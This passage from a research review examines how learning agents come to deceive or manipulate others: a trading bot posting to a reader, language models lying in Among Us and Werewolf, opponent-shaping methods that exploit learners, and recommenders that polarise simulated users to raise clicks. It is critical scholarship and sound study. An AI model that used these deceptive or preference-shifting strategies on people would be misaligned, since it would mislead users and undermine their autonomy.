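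This calculation could understate or overstate the evidence for an effect. Both versions traded on the same five days, so comparing them day by day would remove much of the variation and might reveal a clear effect. But the nine assets often rise and fall together, so they don't amount to nine independent tests.

The first two columns also show how far results can move without any posts. Adding a silent reader to the market raised the learner's average profit on Tesla by $662 and lowered it on AMD by $400. On Nvidia, the learner's median profit was $1,721 alone, $451 in the silent runs and $1,724 when posting. These figures suggest that the silent runs may simply have gone badly, and that much of the apparent benefit of posting on Nvidia could come from comparing it with a poor baseline.

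There is even less evidence that the posts hurt the reader. The reader lost about $2.50 more with the posts, with a standard error of around $14, and did better with them in five of the nine cases. The learner's trading seems to have mattered far more than its posts. When the silent learner joined the market, the reader's average result fell by $28, from a profit of $11 to a loss of $17.

If the reader lost only $2.50 more, nearly all of the learner's extra $270 must have come from somewhere else, most likely from trades with the recorded orders. The reader's purchases could have raised the price slightly before the learner sold to someone else, and a learner that trades thousands of shares over an hour would need to gain only a few cents on each to make that much. Byrd reports profits but not price movements, so this step in the belief route remains a guess. The learner also added only about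 two posts a minute to a supply of roughly a hundred, from which the reader saw a random sample, so its posts may have had little effect on what the reader believed.

The setting also favoured the learner, because these results come from the same hour of recorded trading that it had gone through five times in training. It could therefore exploit price movements it had already seen. In separate tests without the reader, its average profit fell to $20 on a later half-hour of the same day. Byrd deliberately used the training hour to study how the two programs interact, but the results don't show that the learner could manipulate a reader in a market it had not seen.

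A better control would have the learner post just as often, but in a random tone each time. If profits fell, the difference must come from the choice of tone. A record of the tones the learner chose would show whether it talked a stock up before selling it. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with one that learns how far to trust the feed, and finding out how much manipulation it takes before that reader ignores the posts.

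## Games: misleading opponents and shaping what they learn

Researchers who study games usually train every player, so the observers can learn too. The researchers can also choose exactly what to reward. An agent rewarded only for winning has to discover deception on its own, whereas a bonus for misleading others directly encourages deception.

### Rewarding only victory

Poker programs such as Pluribus, which learned to bluff by playing only for chips, are the classic example of agents that learn to mislead opponents. Pluribus's training method belongs to the counterfactual regret minimisation family, which Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, credits with great success in both two-player and multiplayer games. A poker program can mislead only through its bets, while players in hidden-role games can also say whatever they like.

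Among Us is the hidden-role game that researchers now use most with language models. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or two are impostors who try to kill them. Only the impostors know each player's role. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave 18 language models the rules but no examples and no advice about lying, and ran 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They used the Elo system from chess to rate each model separately as a crewmate and as an impostor. An impostor rated 1,600 should beat crewmates who average 1,500 about 64% of the time, so a win adds 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points, and a loss takes away about 20.

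Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models, but as crewmates they were no better than smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving more at deceiving than at detecting deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect of scale in an earlier game called Hoodwinked, where GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did.

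None of the 18 models had trained on Among Us, so the ratings show a general ability carrying over to the game. They also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differed in many other ways. The biggest problem is that the ratings depend only on who won. An impostor that wins because time runs out, or because it kills enough crewmates, gains "deception" points even if it misled no one.

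### Asking the crewmates what they think

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measured deception separately from winning by asking players what they believed. In more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models, each player estimated the probability that each other player was an impostor, before and after a discussion. An impostor's deception score is the crewmates' average suspicion of it before the discussion minus the average after. If four crewmates' suspicion averages 25% before and 35% after, the impostor scores −0.10.

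When every player in a game used the same model, the average score was negative for all 21 models. Among the open models, larger ones were better at identifying impostors but no better at misleading crewmates. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection skill (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22) and somewhat more strongly with a measure of survival and progress (0.47).

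This casts serious doubt on whether Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings measure deception. But it doesn't show that the impostors' lies failed. Crewmates share true evidence during a discussion, so suspicion of an impostor may rise even if everything the impostor said helped its case. Testing whether the lies helped would require replaying the same meeting with the impostor silent. Mirakhor's simulator also checked players' claims about where they had been and could alert listeners when it detected a lie, which made lying harder than in the ordinary game.

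The simulator also helped the impostors. Without help, they often confessed or mentioned the room where the killing took place, so the simulator gave each one an alibi and a choice of three cover stories, and blocked statements that would give the impostor away. With this filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% with it off. Because the models needed this much support, they discovered little of the deception for themselves.

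*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar result. In 1,100 games of Among Us, the agents mostly equivocated rather than lied outright, and their deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

Better reasoning may mainly help the players who lack information. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes an arena where language-model agents compete, reports on an entry for Mafia, a game similar to Among Us but without tasks. The entry's developers added better-organised observations, explicit reasoning about beliefs and goals, and lessons from self-play. Its success rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60%, while its success rate as a member of the mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Because the mafia side had little room to improve, the results don't show whether the agent got better at deception.

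Training on the game itself would test more directly whether a reward for winning teaches deception. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained a single model by self-play in every role of Werewolf, another relative of Mafia. But the model first learned from conversations between human experts, so it may have copied some of its lies from them. The reward was also crude, because one team always wins, even when both play badly.

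### A bonus for being misjudged

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, rewarded agents directly for misleading others about their role. In their game, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of a map, one red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue and green can't see anyone else's team. Nobody can talk, so they have to judge one another by their movements and shots. (Most tests of language models cover only speech, although *Lies We Can See* (2026) has rebuilt Among Us in Minecraft so that agents can mislead in both ways.)

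The bonus depends on how an observer would interpret an action a:

ρ = π\*(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)

Here P(z) is the observer's current belief that the agent has role z, π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, and π\*(a) is that probability for the agent's true role. The agent must estimate all three from the observer's point of view. An observer who reasons correctly would multiply its belief in the true role by ρ, so the agent receives a bonus of −log ρ, which is positive when that belief falls.

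Suppose a blue player thinks a stranger is equally likely to be red or green. A red player would walk towards the general 60% of the time, and a green player 20% of the time. If the stranger walks towards the general, ρ is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so blue's belief that the stranger is red rises from 50% to 75%, and a red stranger loses 0.41. Suppose also that a red player would walk towards the trees 10% of the time, and a green player 50% of the time. If the stranger walks towards the trees instead, ρ is 0.1 / 0.3, so blue's belief falls from 50% to 17%, and a red stranger gains 1.10.

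Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without, setting the bonus to make up roughly a quarter of red's reward. By the end of training, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. Aitchison and colleagues report that a blue player who relied only on the number of players in each team would have scored 0.659, and they conclude that the deception left blue worse off than having no observations at all. The data are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.08 and ±0.07, so they overlap, and both include 0.659.

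The bonus had little effect on winning. Red gets 10 points for killing the general, loses 10 if blue completes the rescue, and gets 5 if time runs out. It averaged −7.21 points with the bonus and −8.71 without it. Aitchison and colleagues don't give win rates, but if no game had run out of time, these scores would mean red won about 14% of games with the bonus and 6% without it. The difference appeared only at the end of training.

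Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Either deception was worth less to them than it seems, or it was too hard to find by trial and error. The results with the bonus therefore show that agents can learn to mislead when researchers reward them for it, but are not evidence that they will do so unprompted. The green players are better evidence of that, because they had no bonus but became increasingly deceptive during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players had started to pass themselves off as green, so blue players became hostile to anyone who looked green, and green players had to look like something else to survive.

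The agents needed their estimates of others' beliefs only to calculate the bonus, so they could play without that part of the network once training ended. Although an explicit model of belief guided red's training, the trained player can mislead blue without working out what blue believes, much like Byrd's spoofing agent.

### The same reward for telling the truth

A reward for changing beliefs can also teach agents to inform one another. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train crewmates in a version of Among Us with one impostor. Before and after each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote out. It adds up the probabilities they give to the true impostor, and pays the speaker the change in that total:

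reward = B(after) − B(before)

If three crewmates assign the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before another crewmate's message, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.6. Sarkar and colleagues reversed the sign of this reward when they trained impostors, so an impostor who sent the same message would receive −0.6.

They also trained the crewmates as listeners, by raising the probability each one assigned to the true impostor after hearing a message. With both additions, a small model of 1.5 billion parameters won twice as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that gain came from the listening training rather than the speaking reward. The crewmates also won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors trained specifically to beat them. Those impostors learned to accuse other players and talk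 like crewmates, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

The crewmates lied too, sometimes inventing evidence against the real impostor, because they were rewarded for moving listeners towards the right answer whether or not their reasons were true. To reward true statements, training would have to check the statements as well as their effect. Even the effect could be measured only because the program had a record of who the impostor was. A company training a chatbot on open questions often wouldn't have a known right answer to measure against.

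Learning together also sometimes led all the crewmates to stop speaking during discussions. Only the impostor spoke, so they voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game this way at first, but the strategy would fail as soon as an impostor learned to keep quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the silence by including one crewmate whose policy never changed.

A speaker can also benefit from changing beliefs without leaving anyone misinformed on average. Suppose a professor wants every student hired, a third of the students are strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, half of those recommended are strong. The employer knows exactly how the professor chooses but still hires everyone recommended, two thirds of the class. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and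 colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of problem to written letters. Its method searches for the instructions that make a language model's letters benefit the sender most when the receiver knows the sender's policy. The method reproduced the known solutions in simple cases.

### Shaping an opponent's next step

Another way to influence a learning agent is to change what it learns from one game to the next, which researchers call opponent shaping. They usually study it in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players meet repeatedly and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, used these payoffs, with the agent's first:

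| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two ordinary learners, each treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, end up defecting and score about −2 a round.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, was the first well-known way out. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

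V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂) / ∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and η sets its size. The agent therefore evaluates its policy by how well it will do after the opponent has learned from that policy. The agent can influence the opponent's learning step because its own play determines which changes increase the opponent's reward.

Suppose one policy earns the agent −1.60 now, but leads the opponent to cooperate 5 percentage points less often after its update. Since the opponent's cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, the agent will then earn −1.70. Another policy earns −1.65 now but leads the opponent to cooperate 5 points more often, which brings the agent to −1.55. An ordinary learner prefers the first policy and a LOLA agent prefers the second.

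When two LOLA agents train together, they often arrive at tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperation is stable as long as the players care enough about the next round.

LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, however, and can do badly when it isn't. In Lu and colleagues' version of the chicken game, two players drive at each other, and a player who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves. If neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents go straight early on to teach the other player to swerve. This earned them 0.94 against ordinary learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, both went straight early on and they averaged −85.96.

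### Learning across an opponent's whole training

LOLA also looks only one step ahead and requires the opponent's learning rule. Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, avoids both limits by treating the opponent's whole training as one long game. In each round of this longer game, the two policies play each other, the opponent updates its policy from the result, and M-FOS chooses the policy it will use next. Each run starts with a new opponent and lasts 100 rounds. M-FOS uses the total scores from many runs to improve how it chooses policies. It doesn't need the opponent's learning rule, although in these small games it had access to the opponent's current policy.

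| Agent | Opponent | Agent's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against an ordinary learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between exploiting it and giving it reasons to cooperate again. The learner scored less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The learner kept changing its policy in small steps, each in response to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

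M-FOS couldn't do this to an opponent that saw its next policy in advance and immediately played the best response. Instead it learned extortion, a strategy that Press and Dyson had discovered mathematically in 2012. An extorter makes sure that the opponent gains by cooperating, but takes most of the benefit. For example, if the opponent always cooperates and the extorter does so in 70% of rounds, the extorter averages −0.70 and the opponent −1.60. That is still better for the opponent than −2, so it cooperates. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against the opponent that saw its policy in advance.

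Stable cooperation between M-FOS agents required a more elaborate training setup. Lu and colleagues first paired the agents with ordinary learners, then gradually with one another. Most ended up playing a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

The result against LOLA is less secure than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better score. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but when it was trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning, the two cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

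### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS to Gemma 2, a small Google language model with 2 billion parameters. Two copies played simple games by replying with a single letter. One was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after 100 rounds, to maximise its total payoff over all of them, so each of its updates covered several of the opponent's.

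In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In chicken, a player gets 3 for going straight and 1 for swerving, but both lose 5 if they crash. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a stag alone gets 0, while a player who hunts a hare gets 3 if the other hunts a stag and 1 if both hunt hares.

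| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent cooperated nearly all the time while the shaper defected. In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, but every pair with a shaper settled on hunting stags.

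Garcia Segura and colleagues also report cooperation in an altered prisoner's dilemma, with scores of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its opponent. But they had raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which gave it a direct incentive to bring about cooperation. The stag hunt is better evidence that shaping can benefit both sides, because its payoffs were the same for both players.

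The shaper had more information than its opponent, but this alone doesn't explain its success. When the researchers gave an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each 20-round game, it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the informed learner averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. The researchers then changed the letters that the opponent used for its moves, which changed the opponent's initial habits, and the informed learner averaged 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00.

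### When the opponent has to keep learning

Bluffing at the equilibrium rate and cooperating through tit-for-tat can both work against an opponent that has stopped learning, as long as its fixed policy responds in the right way. Extortion needs an opponent that shifts toward whatever earns it more reward, because against one that always defects, the extorter gets −2 at best. M-FOS's back-and-forth exploitation also needs the opponent to keep learning, and to learn gradually.

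In the language-model experiments, Garcia Segura and colleagues measured the scores after training, so the shaper needed a learning opponent to create the exploitation but not to benefit from it. It is odd that the opponent didn't learn to always defect during training, since that would have earned it at least 1 point a round. Most likely, it had come to cooperate so consistently that it almost never tried anything else. In another test, both players started out choosing the same move 99% of the time, and some never changed until the researchers rewarded them for exploring. An opponent that explores more might be much harder to exploit.

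A useful control would pair the shaper with an opponent whose policy never changes. If the shaper still earned nearly 4, it would merely have found a good response to an easily exploited opponent. The researchers also trained a new shaper for each opponent, so they haven't shown that a trained shaper could exploit a learner it hadn't trained against.

Later work has concentrated on making shaping both cooperative and practical. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims for language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, using a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual choice. With two players, the method replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

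A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] × A₂(t)

as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out. The sum covers all earlier times k, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how much weight the other player gets. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.2 and benefits the other player by 1, and βγ is 0.5. If things have gone well for the agent so far, with a sum of 1, the action is worth −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and becomes more likely. If they have gone badly, with a sum of −1, it is worth −0.7. The agent thus learns to return favours and punish harm.

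Larger models may not be better protected against opponents that take into account how they learn. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models in a seeker-hider game against an opponent that models how others learn. The 3-billion-parameter model scored −4.9 as the seeker and −11.1 as the hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored −13.0 and −16.1. Scores didn't rise steadily with size or with how much reasoning the researchers requested.

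*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies LOLA's idea directly to beliefs. Its agent calculates how its actions will change an opponent's beliefs over the next several steps, and adjusts its policy based on how those changes affect its own reward. The game's payoffs determine whether the agent learns to inform, conceal or confuse, so the designer doesn't have to specify this. The method improved play in small controlled games, but in richer hidden-role games its results depended heavily on how well the agent estimated future reward and on the size of its learning steps.

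## Recommender systems that change users' preferences in simulation

A recommender system chooses which videos, articles or products each user sees. Like a learning opponent in a game, the user responds and changes over many rounds, but usually isn't trying to beat anyone. A system rewarded for clicks can get more reward by changing what the user wants. Researchers call this change a preference shift, and often use "preference" to cover opinions and beliefs too. Most of their simulations represent preferences, opinions and beliefs alike by what the user tends to choose.

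### Clicks now and clicks later

A system with an immediate objective ranks items by how likely the user is to click on them now. At each step t it chooses the item a that maximises

E[r_t | h_t, a]

where E means the average, r_t is the reward (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), and h_t is the user's history so far. A system with a long-run objective looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

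where γ is the discount factor. Pinterest's researchers use a sum of this kind in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), where a recommendation earns credit for the engagement that follows it in the same session.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A news feed shows a reader one article on each of two days. The reader clicks on local news 50% of the time and on crime stories 40%. But being shown a crime story on the first day makes the reader think the town is dangerous, which raises the chance of clicking on a second crime story to 80%.

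The immediate system shows local news on both days and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click on average. The long-run system shows crime on both days and gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. It gets 0.1 fewer clicks on the first day and 0.3 more on the second, which is worthwhile whenever γ exceeds one third.

The system that optimizes for immediate clicks would also change this reader's preferences if crime stories were already the more popular choice. But the extra clicks on the second day would not affect its decision unless they influenced it through retraining or selection among models.

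A short horizon can also make a system more likely to use some kinds of influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only immediate reward keeps choosing clickbait, but optimizing long-run reward gives it an incentive to stop. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

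They also prove a result in the other direction. If a system can permanently move a user from one state of mind to another, and the changed user brings a higher average reward than the system could otherwise get, the best policy will make the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward only once, in making the change, and gains more at every later step.

### Polarising readers to please them later

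Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy. Their system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each simulated user has a separate chance of clicking on articles from each kind of source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The other four types of user are strongly right-wing, moderately left-wing, moderately right-wing and centrist.

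In the simulation, partisan users become more partisan when they see articles from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this idea from research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the resulting chance at 75%.

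Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If the system shows four right-wing articles first, they bring an average of 0.4 clicks but raise the chance of a click on each left-wing article to 75%. The remaining 26 articles, all left-wing, then bring an average of 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

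The system used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. Its only inputs were the number of articles it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed the users' politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and went back to left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on types of user that were not included in training.

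Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it acts differently from the policy that the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected later preferences. This is dependence, applied to recommenders. They inferred the difference from the pattern of recommendations rather than by training the second policy, but the inference is strong. If right-wing articles had no effect on later clicks, showing them to a known left-winger would only lose clicks. The polarising rule doesn't apply to centrists, and the system gave the centrist user what that user already liked, which further supports the inference.

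The system's gain from tampering is harder to judge. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the system with a crude policy that recommended the first ten articles at random, then kept to whichever source had the best record. The crude policy earned about as much. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on manipulation when another policy would have done nearly as well.

But the crude policy also polarises people. About a third of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. With the invented factor of 1.2 per article, three such articles would raise the strong left-winger's 40% to 69%. A better comparison would be the best policy that never shows partisans articles from the opposing side.

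Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that existing remedies for the related problem of agents tampering with their own reward functions don't work for recommenders. Several require that the user's hidden preferences have no effect on what the system observes next. But a recommender learns mainly from clicks, which depend on those preferences, so it would have little to learn from if it met this requirement.

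Another remedy is to model the user's preferences at the start, then reward the system for the clicks this model predicts rather than the clicks the user actually makes. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences, but the model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would still rarely see political articles. Keeping the model current requires estimating how the user's preferences would have changed without the system's influence.

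### Predicting and penalising a shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) aims to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. The researchers train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed formula turns these into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

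To test a new recommender, the program lets it choose what a user sees next, uses the network to draw the user's likely choice, adds that choice to the user's history, and repeats. Many runs together forecast how preferences would change across the whole population.

Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with two reference points. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts and treat as an approximation to having no recommender. The penalised system then maximises the sum over time of

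r(u_t) + r(u₀) + r(u_t^random)

where r(u) is the value of the chosen item to someone with preferences u. The three terms use the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and preferences after a random feed.

Suppose a system has turned a cookery fan into a fan of celebrity gossip. The penalised system adds up a video's value under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences a random feed would have produced. With invented numbers, a gossip video might be worth 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.8, and a cookery video 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, for a total of 1.8. The penalised system therefore recommends the cookery video, although the user would now enjoy the gossip more.

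The experiment used simulated users, because nobody can check a forecast against a real person's hidden preferences. These users gradually adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see, a rule adapted from an economic model. Certain preferences also make their choices more predictable, which raises engagement. The long-run system drove most users towards the same preferences, and the immediate system did so to a lesser degree.

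The table gives average totals for systems trained directly on these users.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run system achieved the highest engagement with items that the original users would have found worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by 2.21, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but few companies would agree, especially since the penalised system got less engagement than the plain immediate one. The penalised immediate system looks like a better option because it did better than the plain immediate system in all three columns, though Carroll and colleagues consider its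 behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

The last two columns are also part of what the penalised systems were trained to maximise, so higher numbers there show that the training worked, but not that users would be better off.

A company would usually have to train on predicted users rather than real ones. When Carroll and colleagues did this and tested the systems on the original simulated users, the penalty reduced the long-run system's engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. The loss was smaller partly because the unpenalised system had learned less well.

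The network also made the worst system, the unpenalised long-run one, look safer than it was. It estimated that this system's choices would be worth 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences, but the true figure was −0.08. But it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one.

### Where the users' rule comes from

The main weakness of both experiments is that the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system showed partisans articles from the opposing side because the simulation made those articles polarising. If the articles had made partisans more moderate, the same system would have avoided them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setting in which a system that optimises for the long run would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments therefore show that the incentive exists under a given rule and that ordinary training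 can lead a system to exploit it, but measuring the size of the effect in people would take experiments on real feeds.

Changing how simulated users respond to recommendations can remove the effect altogether. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who strongly opposes a proposal (−1) repeatedly receives articles in favour of it (+1). A user who clicks on everything ends up with a weighted average of the two positions. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.4, the final opinion is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which is mild support. But a user who gradually spends less time on the platform returns to −1.

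Researchers can take such rules from existing theories or learn them from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) used real film data only to initialise a simulation in which recommendations change users' interests, including their interest in harmful content. Their policies were better than the alternatives at getting clicks while reducing harm, but this result depends on their model of how interests change.

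Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, rely on real records much more heavily. Their recommender deliberately leads users towards an item that the platform has chosen. To interest a science-fiction fan in a comedy, for example, it might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. (Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, similarly rewarded agents for polarising or depolarising simulated users.) Part of the reward is the increase in predicted interest,

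log P(target | history + path) − log P(target | history)

where P is the probability that the user accepts the target item, and the path is the series of recommendations leading up to it. Raising P from 1% to 3% earns log 3, or about 1.1. The recommender also earns reward when users are likely to accept the items along the way.

With standard training, the recommender soon gave every user nearly the same path, with the maximum of ten items. Each extra item raised the reward on average, so adding items was easier to learn than choosing good ones. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward per item, so that length alone no longer increased the reward.

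The simulated user is a model trained on real interactions, including film ratings and book purchases. It predicts what someone with a given history will choose next, not how a recommendation changes that person. People who watched *Zootopia* after *WALL-E* may have liked comedies all along. Adding *Zootopia* to a history can then raise the predicted interest in comedy even if watching it changes nobody's taste. Trading researchers face the same problem when they estimate the effect of a false order from records of genuine ones. Records in which a recommender had picked some items at random would help to distinguish changes in taste from tastes people already had.

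Language models can also replace hand-written rules for how users' opinions change. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an opinion between −1 and 1. A language model wrote the users' posts and determined how each reader's opinion changed. Recommendations either created new connections or showed posts to more people, favouring users with shared contacts or similar opinions. The spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral were up to 0.12 higher with recommendations than without. The recommenders followed fixed rules and earned no reward, so the experiment is evidence that recommendations can influence simulated users' opinions, but not that recommenders learn to exploit that influence.

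In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on data from X and Weibo to act as social media users, then had a recommender learn to adjust what those users saw. Its goals included more contact between people with opposing views and less misinformation, so it had no incentive to make users easier to satisfy. A direct test would reward a recommender for the long-run engagement of simulated users, then check whether it had learned to change their preferences. Even then, a language model might respond to a post quite differently from a person.

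### Which changes count as manipulation

People's preferences change without any recommender, so a standard that forbids all change would be useless. Carroll and colleagues (2022) used a random feed to try to separate acceptable changes from suspect ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that this approach ignores whether the user welcomes the change. Someone who wants to learn to love jazz may need a carefully chosen series of recordings. A random feed might never produce that change, so the penalty would count against a recommender that did.

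Ashton and Franklin would instead rely on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care about how their preferences change, and may accept a change that comes from study but not one that comes from hidden pressure. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers.

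They acknowledge that their own proposal could fail if a recommender changed the meta-preferences first. For example, it might persuade someone that celebrity gossip is harmless fun, and then supply more gossip with that person's approval. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard it would be to change them.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues treats the problem more formally. It gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind, so a standard has to specify which one judges the system's actions. Two examples cause most of the trouble:

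- Bob would object to seeing conspiracy theories, and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100.
- Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant could encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he will hate it.

The paper examines eight standards, and each fails in at least one case.

| Whose judgement counts | A case where the standard fails |
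|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Over three steps Bob's values add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. |
| The user at the end | Only the converted Bob judges, so even a single step is enough to justify converting him. |
| The user at the start | The system makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes. |
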